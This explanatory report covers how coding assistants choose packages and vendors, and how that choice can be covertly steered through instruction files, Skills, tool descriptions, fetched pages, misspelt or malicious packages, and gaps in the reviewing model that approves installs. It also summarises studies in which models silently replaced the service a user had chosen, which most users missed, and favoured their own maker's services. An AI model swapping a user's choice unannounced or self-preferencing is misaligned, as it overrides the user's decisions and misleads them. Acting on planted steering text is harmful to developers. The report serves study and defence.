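# Covert steering of coding assistants toward particular vendors and packages

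## How a coding assistant comes to choose a package or vendor

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are language model products that write or edit software. Many can also run commands and install software on the developer's computer by themselves, and developers call these agents. Agents make decisions that programmers used to make, such as which library to build on, which cloud service to open an account with, and which settings to accept. Covert steering means deliberately changing which product the assistant picks without the user knowing.

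Covert steering can affect requests that leave the choice of product to the assistant. For example, a developer with a half-built web application might type "add email sending to this app" without naming a product. A number of companies sell email delivery, and the assistant could also write the mailing code itself. The developer may never compare these options.

### Packages, registries and dependencies

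Programmers usually build applications partly from packages, which are bundles of reusable code that they download and call from their own programs. Choosing a package often means choosing a vendor too. For example, a company that sells email delivery will usually publish a package for using its service, and the developer has to open an account with that company and put its key into the app before the package can send any mail.

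Packages are kept in a package registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. According to npm's *About packages and modules*, each package on the npm registry has a package.json file that describes it, and a JavaScript program loads the code with an import or require line. Both open-source developers and companies publish to npm after signing up for an account, so a plausible package name doesn't guarantee who published it.

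A package that a project needs is called a dependency. The project's dependencies are listed in a manifest, which is package.json in JavaScript and often requirements.txt or pyproject.toml in Python. Packages have dependencies of their own, so one install command can bring in code from many authors the developer has never heard of.

### The text the model works from

An assistant consists of a model and a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, permissions and instructions. Raschka argues in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications this surrounding system matters as much as the model. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the agent's work as a loop of gathering context, taking action and checking the result. The context is all the text the model has in front of it at a given moment. The email request is one short piece of that text, and other people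 wrote much of the rest.

The model also draws on what it learned in training. It connects email, and perhaps the app's framework, with certain product names because those words appeared together in the code, tutorials, forum answers and documentation it was trained on. Anyone who publishes such text may contribute to these associations. The model's maker decides which text to include, then trains the model further on chosen examples and ratings. What the model learned can become outdated. Ong notes in *Claude Code's Search Stack* that in March 2026 Anthropic gave May 2025 as the date up to which Claude Opus 4.6 had reliable knowledge. That model could learn of a later price change or security incident only from something it looked up.

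The harness also loads text before the developer types anything, and none of it appears on the developer's screen. The system prompt comes first. It contains standing instructions from the assistant's maker, or from an operator who has built a product on another company's model. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* tells users, "You never see it." In its sample session, the material loaded at the start comes to about 7,850 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 45 for the user's first request.

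The choice depends partly on instruction files. Codex reads a file called AGENTS.md before doing any work, according to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, or can read AGENTS.md instead. An individual developer can write such a file, a team can share one through the project's repository, and an administrator can deploy one across a whole organisation. Anyone whose edit the team accepts can therefore add a line to the shared file about which email provider to use. Anthropic treats these files as context, not enforced rules, so the model tends to follow such a line but may not.

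Claude Code also keeps a memory of notes that the model writes from a user's corrections and preferences. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes load at the start of each session. If an email vendor was chosen in an earlier session, a note about it can lead the model to choose the same vendor again.

Skills are reusable instruction files that anyone, including a vendor, can write. OpenAI's *Agent Skills* defines a Skill as a folder with a SKILL.md file, which must contain a name and a description, plus optional scripts and reference material. Claude Code loads the descriptions at the start and the full text only when the model uses the Skill. Resend, which sells email delivery, offers Skills that a developer can add to Cursor, Codex, Claude Code and other assistants with one command. Anthropic's plugin page *Resend*, which offers the Skills together with the company's own add-on,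 showed 3,577 installs.

The agent starts on the request and opens the project's files. If the manifest already lists an email package, the obvious choice is to use it. Otherwise the agent may follow a hint in the README or the existing code, which the repository's contributors wrote. Outsiders can also contribute by proposing a change, called a pull request. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, point out that projects often merge documentation-only changes automatically. When the agent reads a file, the developer sees a brief notice but not the file's contents.

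The agent may also look for information outside the project. Ong, who inspected a copy of Claude Code's program code, distinguishes between web searches, which Anthropic runs, and fetches of a single known page. In a search, the text comes from whoever wrote the web pages, and the search provider decides which pages appear. In a fetch, only the page's owner controls the text, although Claude Code often has a second model call summarise it before the agent reads it. Vendors prepare for both. Resend's *AI onboarding* offers its documentation as plain-text pages, through an add-on, and in an llms.txt file, which websites publish to guide AI systems through their content.

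Such add-ons are called MCP servers because they offer tools to an assistant through the Model Context Protocol. The add-on's author writes a listing for each tool, made up of a name and a description, which the assistant uses to decide whether to call the tool. A developer who connects two email services in effect lets each add-on's author present that service to the model in a few lines.

A single request doesn't necessarily use all these sources. Ong identified the ways Claude Code can find information but could not determine how often it uses each one.

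### From the choice to running code

*Resend*, a page by Amplifying, a research company that serves software vendors, shows an exchange in which Claude Code was asked to "add email functionality to this app". Claude Code recommended Resend as offering developers the best experience for transactional email (such as receipts and password resets) in that kind of app, and gave the command to install it. Resend also led the email category, at 52%, when Amplifying surveyed a newer model in July 2026. Such an answer gives a developer a technical reason to consider, but doesn't show whether the preference came from training, a Skill or a web page.

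The agent then writes an import line at the top of a source file, such as `import { Resend } from 'resend'`, and builds the mailing function on it. After that, undoing the choice means rewriting code. *What Claude Code Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) states that the tool the agent picks is the one that ships.

The assistant then issues the install command, `npm install resend`. Whether a person approves it depends on the harness and its settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer gets a prompt before most shell commands. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in the developer's place. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. By default, the reviewing model allows the assistant to install dependencies that the project has already declared. The rules that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his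 weblog exclude package names that the assistant picked itself, because of the risk of misspelt or malicious packages, so the command in the example would go to review.

The reviewing model gets limited information about how the agent made its choice. In the requests that Claude Code itself sends, it receives the user's messages, the CLAUDE.md text and most of the agent's actions, but not the contents of the files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic leaves these out so that hostile text in them cannot manipulate the reviewer directly. This also hides any influence a web page had on the choice. The reviewer's task is to stop dangerous actions, which does not include choosing a legitimate vendor that merely suits the project badly.

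Installing a package often does more than copy files. Python's installer, pip, can automatically download, build and install a package from a source distribution. The Python Enhancement Proposals, the language's standards documents, describe it doing this for indirect dependencies too. Building runs code that the package's author wrote, with the developer's own permissions, as the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why Installing a Python Package Can Run Code* explains. The installer only unpacks a wheel, the pre-built format, so no build code runs. The unpacked code can still run when the program imports the package, or whenever Python starts. A malicious release of litellm in March 2026 ran at startup and sent cloud credentials to an attacker's server, even for people who never imported the package.

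JavaScript package installers have recently become stricter about letting packages run code during installation. Under npm's old defaults, every direct and indirect dependency could run its own install script (Nesbitt, *npm's defaults are bad*, 2026). The attacker who compromised the axios package in March 2026 relied on this. The tampered release pulled in a second package, whose install script put a remote-control program on the developer's machine. Version 12 of npm, announced in July in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), no longer runs these scripts unless the project allows them. Developers approve packages one at a time, and npm records the approvals in package.json, according to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Two rival installers, pnpm and Bun, had already made the same change. Older versions of npm still run install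 scripts by default, and on any version a package's ordinary code runs once the app imports it.

Bagmar and Saraf use the term "install gap" to mean that nothing checks a package's authenticity, name or version after documentation mentions it and before its code runs. A person might notice an odd spelling or an unfamiliar address before running the install command, but when an agent installs packages by itself, no one has that chance. The new npm default limits what a wrong package can do during installation, but it does not check that the package is the one the developer needed.

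### What counts as covert steering

Covert steering requires that someone intends to change the assistant's pick and that the user is unaware of the influence. A vendor with a good email service can steer covertly without making any false statements.

Assistants also have preferences that nobody intended. A model may favour one email service simply because its training text contained many examples of it. Provider bias is a model's systematic preference for some companies' services when the user has named none, whatever the cause. Evidence of provider bias therefore does not by itself show that anyone steered the model, or that the favoured service is better. Ong and Vikati concede that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data.

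Open marketing is deliberate, but the user can see it. A developer who installs Resend's Skill knows that the assistant will now get advice about email from Resend. Documentation for assistants on a vendor's own site is open in the same sense. Cases are harder to classify when the vendor has hidden nothing but the user still doesn't know of the influence. For example, a colleague may later work in a repository that already contains the Skill, or an agent may fetch a vendor's page that the developer never sees. Whether this is covert steering depends on the vendor's intent. A page that explains how to use the product is ordinary documentation, but a page whose author counted on the assistant presenting a sales pitch as its own advice meets both conditions for covert steering.

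An honest technical judgement can lead to the same recommendation as covert steering. The assistant may pick a service because it fits the app's framework and takes little code to set up. A single answer is not enough to tell which explanation is right. It is more useful to compare what the assistant picks with and without the suspect text, keeping everything else the same, and to look for evidence of who put the text there and why.

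### Mention, choice and installation

Influence can show at three points, and a measurement at one of them is a poor stand-in for another.

A mention is the weakest way for a product to appear in an assistant's answer, since the assistant may bring it up only to advise against it. Ong and Vikati separate bare mentions from alternative picks, which the assistant recommends as a second choice, and from the primary pick, its main recommendation. Only the primary pick counts as a choice here, so a vendor could double its mentions without ever becoming the service the assistant builds on.

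A tester can check the computer itself to see what was installed. Bagmar and Saraf inspect the project's environment after each run to see which packages and versions it contains and where they came from. The assistant's closing message is not enough, since an agent can install a package and only afterwards warn about it. A package the assistant chooses may also never be installed, because the developer refuses the command, the reviewing model blocks it, or the assistant only gives advice. Other packages are installed without the assistant choosing them, as dependencies of the one it picked.

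### Who steers, and what they gain

Recommendations from language models can bring vendors customers. Buttondown, a newsletter service, doubled its monthly growth rate between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and attributed almost all of the additional growth to language models, based on the reasons new users gave for coming. This covers recommendations of every kind, not only those to programmers, and isn't evidence of steering. A coding assistant's recommendation can be worth more in one respect, because the assistant can write the vendor into the product immediately. Resend states its ambition openly in *3 million users*: "We intend to be the email layer underneath all of it." A mention has some value as advertising, but the vendor makes its money when the app goes into use and the customer starts paying.

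The assistant's maker, or the operator who runs it, may sell cloud services or have partners who do, and so stands to gain revenue from each project that uses them. It is also in the strongest position to steer the assistant, through training, the system prompt, the choice of search provider and the directory of add-ons, much of which users cannot inspect. An operator may also have innocent reasons for a preference. An employer that has already paid for one email service will reasonably tell its assistants to use it, and can avoid any question of covertness by telling its developers about the instruction.

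Criminals want their code to run on a developer's machine, where they can steal passwords, login keys and access to company systems. In one incident that Bagmar and Saraf cite, a malicious package replaced an internal dependency of the machine-learning library PyTorch and copied login keys and environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep their secrets. In their own scenario, the attacker only has to publish a package and get a project's setup instructions to point to it, without breaking into the registry or the victim's computer. Another approach is slopsquatting, which means registering a package name that models tend to invent, so that their mistake leads to the registrant's code. While a vendor has to keep a customer for months before the steering is profitable, a thief may need only a single installation, even if the assistant notices the error a minute later and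 removes the package.

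## What assistants choose when nobody asks for a particular product

Coding assistants strongly favour some products even when the request names none and the tester has added nothing to promote one. Any test for steering has to start from this baseline. Academic researchers and two companies that work for software vendors have measured it, first in chat models from 2024 and more recently in coding agents.

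### Provider bias in the models of 2024

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the first large study of provider bias in generated code. The idea came from a debugging session. One of the researchers was building a voice-control program for smart-home devices on Dragonfly, an open-source speech framework, and asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to find a bug. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, a paid service the researcher had not mentioned. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same request, fixed the bug and kept Dragonfly.

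To find out how common this was, the team collected 30 scenarios in which a program usually relies on an outside service or library, such as speech recognition, cloud hosting and payment processing. They split these into 145 requirements and found at least five competing services for each scenario. They combined the requirements with six coding tasks. One task was to write new code, which left the model free to choose a service. In the other five, the model received code that already used a particular service and had to debug it, translate it from Python to Java, add tests, add a feature or remove unused lines. This produced 17,014 prompts.

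The researchers gave the prompts to seven models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V2.5 and Qwen-Plus. They repeated each prompt for new code 20 times and every other prompt five times. Of 610,715 responses, 591,083 contained code they could analyse. A script identified the providers from library names, web addresses and keywords, and the team checked a sample by hand. The makers of these models have since released better ones, so the results are best read as a record of how models behaved in 2024.

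### Measuring concentration with the Gini index

For the new-code task, Zhang and colleagues measured how unevenly each model spread its choices among providers. They used the Gini index, which is better known as a measure of income inequality. The calculation sorts the providers in a scenario from least used to most used. If n is the number of providers and xᵢ is the number of times the model used provider i, the index is:

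G = Σ (2i − n − 1) xᵢ ÷ (n Σ xᵢ)

Suppose a model answers ten times, using two providers once each and a third eight times. The weights (2i − n − 1) are −2, 0 and 2, so the numerator is −2 + 0 + 16 = 14. The denominator is 3 × 10 = 30, so the index is 14/30, or about 0.47. It would be 0 if the model used all the providers equally often.

The index reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of providers, when every pick goes to one provider. That maximum is 0.67 for three providers, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten. Zhang and colleagues count every provider that appeared in any model's answers for a scenario, including those the model being scored never used. If other models had named two more providers in the example above, the counts would become 0, 0, 1, 1 and 8, and the index would rise to 0.68 even though the model's own picks were the same. Scores from different scenarios are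 therefore hard to compare.

The index, which Zhang and colleagues present as a measure of unfairness, measures only concentration. A model that always chose the best product would score the same as one manipulated into always choosing a bad one. In the email scenario, for example, GPT-4o scored 0.85 because 80.4% of its code used SMTP, the standard protocol for sending mail, which no vendor owns. Llama used SMTP in only 19.7% of its code and scored 0.55.

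The median index across models and scenarios was 0.80. Averages for individual models ranged only from 0.77 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.82 for DeepSeek-V2.5. Choices were most concentrated in speech recognition, where the average was 0.91 and DeepSeek used Google's service in 98.6% of its answers. They were least concentrated in authentication (checking who a user is), at 0.66.

Google was the most common provider overall, coming first in 27% to 43% of scenarios depending on the model. This is partly because Google had a suitable service in 28 of the 30 scenarios, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 scenarios that all three companies served, most models favoured Amazon more often than Google. The exceptions were Google's own model, Gemini, which favoured Google in eight of the 15, and Meta's Llama.

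Market share doesn't explain these results. Zhang and colleagues cite a report that put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 32% and Microsoft Azure's at 23%. In the cloud-hosting scenario, more than 30% of the models' code used Amazon, but only 2% used Azure. The wording of the prompts may have contributed, since the template for new code asked for "open-source services", a phrase that doesn't fit commercial hosting. The researchers had no access to the training data, so they could not determine what caused the gap.

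### Replacing a service the user had already chosen

The other five tasks tested something more serious, because the user's code already contained a choice. Zhang and colleagues counted a modification whenever the model returned code that used a different provider's service. The modification ratio is the number of such cases divided by the number of queries:

MR = N_modified ÷ N_total × 100%

They found 11,582 modifications, an average ratio of 2.00%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ratio, at 3.90%, and DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 had the lowest, at 1.40%. Most cases came from translation and debugging, where models often restructure the whole program. When the task was only to add tests or a feature, the ratio was 0.30%.

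Models most often switched code to Google's services (14.9% of the modifications) and most often removed Microsoft's (11.5%). These replacements did not follow the same pattern as the models' choices in new code, which suggests that many were side effects of rewriting and that a general preference for certain companies explains only some of them.

Even rare replacements matter if users don't notice them. In the team's accompanying user study, 87% of participants failed to notice the changed service and accepted the code. After the researchers pointed out the change, 60% were concerned about losing control over the decision. A change from a free service to a paid one can also leave the user with an unexpected bill.

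The researchers then tried to reduce the bias by adding instructions to the prompt. They used 20 prompts for new code and 200 that contained code, and deliberately included many that had triggered replacements before. The starting ratio was therefore about 30%, compared with 2% in the full dataset. The table gives the averages across the seven models.

| Instruction added to the prompt | Average modification ratio |
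|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Reason step by step | 26.8% |
| Do not change the service | 19.9% |
| Use this named service | 10.0% |
| Debiasing prompt from earlier research | 41.3% |
| Answer fairly and objectively | 43.6% |
| Give a quick answer | 43.7% |

Naming the service worked best, but the models still replaced it one time in ten on these difficult prompts. All seven models replaced services more often when given the general request for fairness, possibly because it leads them to reconsider a service the user had already chosen.

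For new code, only one instruction clearly lowered the Gini index. Telling the model to write five versions of the program, each using a different service, reduced the index by 0.10 on average. Because the instruction requires different services, the result doesn't show that the model would choose differently when writing a single version. The user also has to pay for all five versions and then pick one.

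### What Claude Code picked in 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested single answers from chat models, whereas newer studies have tested agents that can inspect and change a project. The February 2026 survey by Ong and Vikati covered 20 categories of tools. They gave Claude Code open-ended requests such as "add user authentication" in four small, newly started projects: a Next.js web application, a React browser application, a Python server and a command-line program. They ran each request three times with each of three Claude models and reset the project after every run. This produced 2,430 responses, of which 2,073 contained an identifiable main pick.

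A few products got nearly all the picks in their categories. GitHub Actions, which tests and releases code automatically, got 152 of 162 picks. Stripe got 64 of 70 picks for payments. Vercel got all 86 deployment picks for the two JavaScript web projects, while Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got none in any project. Amazon had led cloud hosting in Zhang and colleagues' tests of 2024 models. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that an old baseline may be a poor guide to what a current agent picks.

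Preferences also shifted between Claude models released only months apart. In the Next.js project, Ong and Vikati found that Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma, a tool for working with databases, in 79% of its picks in that category. Opus 4.6 chose Drizzle, a newer rival, every time. A tester comparing this year's model with last year's could easily mistake such a change for steering by a vendor.

In many cases the assistant chose no product and wrote the feature itself. Custom code made up 12% of all picks in February. It accounted for 69% of the picks for feature flags (switches that turn a feature on for some users) and all of the authentication picks in the Python project.

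Newer models chose custom code more often. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Ong and Vikati, 2026) repeated the requests in mid-2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Custom code made up 21.4% of picks for Fable 5 and 20.5% for Opus 4.8, compared with 11% for Sonnet 4.5. The clearest change was in caching (keeping a temporary copy of data so that a program runs faster). Sonnet 4.5 never wrote its own cache, while Fable 5 did in 57% of its caching picks.

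| Category | Leading pick, February 2026 (three models) | Leading pick, July 2026 (Fable 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Automated testing and release | GitHub Actions, 94% | GitHub Actions, 100% |
| Payments | Stripe, 91% | Stripe, 100% |
| Interface components | shadcn/ui, 90% | shadcn/ui, 52% |
| Email | Resend, 63% | Resend, 52% |
| Caching | Redis, 42% | Custom code, 57% |
| Feature flags | Custom code, 69% | Custom code, 71% |

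Amplifying, the company behind both surveys, attributes the increase to more capable models, because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 behaved so similarly. That is plausible, but the two newer models also share a later training cutoff, and Amplifying tested them months after the first models, by which time Claude Code itself may have changed.

When an assistant writes custom code, a vendor's product may still replace it later. Fable 5 named a possible replacement in about a third of its custom builds (53 of 163), and it named Redis in all 16 of its home-made caches. A test of steering has to count "no vendor" as a possible outcome, because a vendor could gain picks from features that the assistant would otherwise have written itself, without its competitors losing any.

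The percentages are less exact than they look. In February, Claude Code classified its own answers, and when Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 that it had labelled as custom code, about 80% of the labels were correct. Many categories also contain few answers. Stripe's 100% in July comes from only 21 picks, which are not independent because they came from repeated runs of a handful of requests.

### Different agents, different products

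The choice of agent also affects the result. In *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, Ong (2026) gave the same 60 requests, covering 12 categories and five projects, to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.3, and to Claude Code, running Opus 4.6. Ong first sorted the 1,470 responses with a pattern-matching script that seemed about 90% accurate in spot checks. A manual review of every response then led to 224 corrections, about 15% of the total, so pick rates that nobody has checked by hand call for caution.

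The two agents had the same most common pick in seven of the 12 categories. In six of those seven, the shared pick was custom code. The only named product on which they agreed was Grafana, for collecting logs. The gaps elsewhere were often large:

- For text messages and notifications, Claude Code picked Twilio in 59% of responses and Codex did so in 25%.
- For running code on servers close to users, Codex picked Cloudflare Workers in 49% of responses and Claude Code did so in 9%.
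- For running JavaScript, Claude Code picked Bun in 63% of responses and Codex did so in 13%.

Anthropic owns Bun, so self-interest could explain the last gap. It is a less obvious explanation for the first two. Ong chose the JavaScript and feature-flag categories because each contains a product that one of the two makers had bought, so the 12 categories are not a neutral sample of what developers ask for.

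A company called Armature ran a larger comparison that also included Cursor. According to Pinggy's *What AI Coding Agents Pick When You Let Them Choose Your Stack* (2026), Armature ran 16,893 sessions and published 5,292 of them. Its 1,163 prompt variations imitated four kinds of user, from a beginner describing a symptom to an engineer at a large company with compliance rules. A Gemini model played the developer during the sessions, and another identified the winning product afterwards.

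Given the same task, all three agents picked the same vendor in only 42% of cases. When asked to add a voice agent, Claude Code chose Twilio, Codex chose OpenAI's own service and Cursor chose Vapi. Armature left out more than two thirds of its sessions, which could have affected these figures. The 42% cannot be compared with Ong's seven out of 12, because Ong compared the most common pick in each category, while Armature compared picks on individual tasks.

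The agents also differed in how often they searched the web. Codex did so in 94% of Armature's sessions, Cursor in 67% and Claude Code in about 30%. The less an agent searches, the more its choices depend on what it learned in training rather than on what is on the web that day, so the same attempt at steering could work on one agent and fail on another.

Even the language of the request can affect what an assistant chooses. When Amplifying (2026) asked Claude and two Chinese models, Kimi and GLM, the same questions in English and Chinese, the choices differed.

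Some headline results depend on what the tester counts as a product. Neon won 66% of database picks in Armature's study but none in Amplifying's July survey, partly because the two counted differently. PostgreSQL is a free database program, and Neon is a company that hosts it. Amplifying recorded PostgreSQL as the pick and treated Neon as a place to run it, although the assistant suggested or mentioned Neon in a third of its database answers.

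Both companies have a commercial interest here. Amplifying sells makers of developer tools private benchmarks and advice on changes to documentation and positioning that might win more picks. Armature, in words that Pinggy quotes, "sells growth services to dev tools", and it describes its study as part of its work on influencing agents' choices. Neither business depends on a particular product winning, but both benefit if vendors believe that agents control an important market and that a vendor can change agents' choices. The companies' counts of picks are therefore more trustworthy than their explanations of how to win more.

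### Popularity

The most obvious innocent explanation for assistants' choices is that they pick what most programmers already use. Latendresse, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?*, gave six models 112 Python questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The models imported 87 different libraries, 47 of them from outside Python's standard library. The typical outside library was almost eight years old and had nearly 7,000 stars on GitHub, where users award stars to projects they like. Most also had licences that allow commercial use with few conditions, so a cautious engineer might well have picked the same ones.

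Models also used popular libraries where the task did not require them. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, tested eight models, again mostly from 2024, on 525 Python tasks. The reference solutions to 305 of these tasks did not use NumPy, a library for numerical work, but models used it in answers to 192 of those 305. The prompt told the models to use some external library, which may have encouraged this, although the researchers saw similar preferences when they relaxed the instruction. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. The data library pandas appeared in 58% of tasks, but no model used Polars, its fast-growing rival.

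Twist and colleagues also asked models to write the initial code for five projects that needed high speed or close control of the hardware, for which Python is a poor choice. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. Lack of knowledge did not explain these choices. When asked to rank the best languages for the same projects, the models gave a top recommendation that matched the language they used in only seven of 40 cases. Asking an assistant which product is best is therefore a poor way to predict which one it will install.

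Popularity doesn't fully explain these choices. Redux, long a standard tool for managing data in React applications, was never picked in Ong and Vikati's February survey. PayPal came up 139 times in Armature's sessions, but the assistants never chose it. Enterprise DNA's *Coding agents disagree on vendors 58% of the time* adds that Supabase reportedly has three times as many mentions in training data as Neon, yet assistants chose Neon far more often. That ratio is hard to check because model makers rarely publish their training data. Still, assistants clearly have information about many popular products that they almost never choose. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were trained on data from the same period, yet they chose the same tool for only 80% of the requests given to both. Their maker's later training may explain some of the differences.

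An assistant may also do better work with popular tools. Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, tested five models on 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, solved 80% of the puzzles in Python but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, which are much less common. The researchers then had three assistants build 17 ordinary applications, such as a library management system, with six sets of tools. The assistants usually finished within three attempts when using established tools, but with the less common sets they often needed more than five attempts or never finished.

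Gu and colleagues told the assistants which tools to use in these tests, so the results measure skill more than preference. The results do give a practical reason to favour a popular tool, since the user is more likely to get a working program. The researchers also describe a possible feedback loop, in which assistants work better with popular tools, so developers choose those tools more often, and the new code is used to train the next models. They call their results consistent with such a loop, but they did not measure adoption over time and leave open how much AI adds to the advantages popular tools already had. Newer agents may weaken the loop in some cases, as Claude's switch from Prisma to Drizzle suggests.

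### Documentation and fit with the project

Good documentation could make agents more likely to pick a product, both through their training and when they look the product up. Amplifying suggests that Stripe's documentation for AI systems and its many published code examples may explain its 91% share of payment picks. This is a guess, since nobody has tested how often agents would pick Stripe without them. Armature's sessions offer more direct evidence that agents respond to what they read, because agents regularly chose the email service Postmark over its competitor Mailgun after reading that Mailgun's free plan keeps data for one day. An agent that rejects a product over a real limit in its free plan is doing its job, even though the vendor's wording influenced the outcome.

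What assistants choose depends heavily on the project. In Amplifying's July survey, the leading pick changed with the type of project in 13 of the 20 categories. Fable 5 usually chose Resend for email in the Next.js project, but in the Python project it usually wrote code that sends mail over SMTP. This difference has a technical reason, since the hosting it chose for Next.js cannot keep an SMTP connection open. Codex and Claude Code also tended to agree when a project had an obvious choice. Amplifying found that for limiting how often users can call a service built on Rails, Codex chose the Rack::Attack library in 80% of responses and Claude Code chose it in 73%.

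Convenience for the agent also affects the choice. An agent can finish a feature in its own code without waiting for the user, but a hosted service may require the user to sign up first. In one session, Fable 5 wrote its own login system and explained that Supabase "needs an account and API keys only you can create". The sign-up step can put a good product at a disadvantage even if no competitor has done anything.

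Most of these studies used new or nearly empty projects, where the assistant has the most freedom. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2026) looked at 26,760 changes that five coding agents had proposed to established public projects. Almost 30% of the changes imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. The agents imported 3,988 different outside libraries, far more than the few dozen that Twist and colleagues had found in isolated tasks. Much of that variety probably comes from the projects, since an agent that imports React into a React application is following a decision that someone else made. The script that searched for new dependencies may have missed some, but the low rate suggests that agents seldom bring a new product into an established project. A vendor has the best opportunity to influence agents' choices when a project is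 just starting.

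## Preference for the model maker's own services, and paid placement

Vertical integration bias is a model's tendency to use its maker's services more often than other firms' models do for the same task. The comparison separates this bias from the effects of popularity and good documentation, which can lead any model to favour a product. The name comes from economics, where a vertically integrated firm owns several stages of its own supply chain. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called VIBench to measure the bias. Six of the ten company models tested showed it when writing code in a single answer, and it was usually larger when a model worked as an agent.

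### How VIBench works

VIBench has 20 scenarios in which a Python program needs an outside service, such as speech recognition, translation, file storage or secure password storage. Amazon, Google, Alibaba and the partners Microsoft and OpenAI offer a suitable service for every scenario, and IBM offers one for 16. Each scenario has four tasks. In the file storage scenario, the model has to upload a file, create a temporary download link, read a file's details and list the stored files.

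The researchers wrote each task as a plain instruction, as a program with gaps to fill, and as an instruction followed by a list of services that could do the job. The model was free to use a service that wasn't on the list.

They tested two models each from Google, OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Alibaba. As controls, they used models from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, which had no known ties to the companies whose services were in the benchmark. They counted Microsoft's services as OpenAI's own because the two companies were partners. Each of the 13 models answered every prompt five times, producing 15,600 pieces of code.

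Ten of the models also worked as agents in OpenCode, an open-source harness. In each of 2,000 runs, the agent had to build a ten-file project. Four files matched the scenario's four tasks, and two held helper code. The last four did other jobs, such as translating text or checking it for unsafe content, and the agent could easily have used another company's service for these.

A script identified the companies from library names, web addresses and similar clues. Two of the researchers labelled 400 answers by hand and agreed on 93%. After they resolved their disagreements and refined the script, its labels matched theirs in 398 cases. They refined it on those same 400 answers, so its accuracy on other code may be somewhat lower.

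### Calculating the bias

For each scenario, Catal and colleagues work out how often a model uses its own maker's services and subtract how often the three controls use them. They then average the differences over all the scenarios:

VIB = Σ wₛ (pₛ − cₛ)

Here pₛ is the share of the model's outputs in scenario s that use its maker's services, cₛ is the average share for the three controls, and wₛ is the fraction of the model's outputs that come from scenario s. If a piece of code uses two companies' services, each company gets half a point.

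Suppose the three controls use Google's storage service in 20%, 30% and 40% of their outputs, an average of 30%. A Google model that uses it in 49% scores +19 percentage points. In a second scenario, the controls use Google in 60% of outputs and the Google model does in 55%, for a score of −5 points. If both scenarios have the same number of outputs, the model's overall bias is (19 − 5) ÷ 2 = +7 points.

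The subtraction is necessary because nearly every model often uses Google's services. From the raw counts alone, two models from other companies would look like Google models. Amazon's Nova-2 Lite used Google's services in 44.7% of its single answers and Amazon's in only 11.8%, and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small used Google's in 41.7%.

A measure of concentration can't detect this bias either, because a model can concentrate its choices heavily on companies unrelated to its maker. The researchers calculated a version of the Gini index, which Zhang and colleagues had used for provider bias, and found practically no correlation between it and their measure of this bias in single answers (r = −0.015).

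### What the models chose

| Model | Maker | Bias in single answers (points) | Bias as an agent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | Not tested |
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
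| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | Not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias in single answers, using Google's services in 47.0% of them, compared with 28.2% for the controls. The effects for IBM and Alibaba were statistically significant for three of their four models but small, because hardly any model used those companies' services. Granite 4.0 H Small, for example, used IBM's services in 3.2% of its answers.

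Two models used their own maker's services significantly less often than the controls did. The two Gemini models differed from each other by 23 points and the two Nova models by 26, so a model's bias can't be predicted from its maker alone. These differences also make it less likely that the bias comes from a company-wide policy of promoting its own services, but they don't rule out a decision about one model.

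All seven company models that ran as agents favoured their own maker's services, and the increase in bias over single answers was significant for six of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias doubled. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a bias against Google's services to a 16-point bias towards them, so a tester who looked only at single answers would have missed its bias as an agent.

### Showing the model its options

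Showing the model a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce its bias. In single answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias fell from +30.9 points to −3.5 with the list, while Nova Pro's rose from +4.9 to +16.8. With agents, the list left Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias at about +39 but cut Nova Pro's from +51.0 to +10.6. Catal and colleagues found no significant difference between the three prompt forms after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the figures for individual models are only a rough guide.

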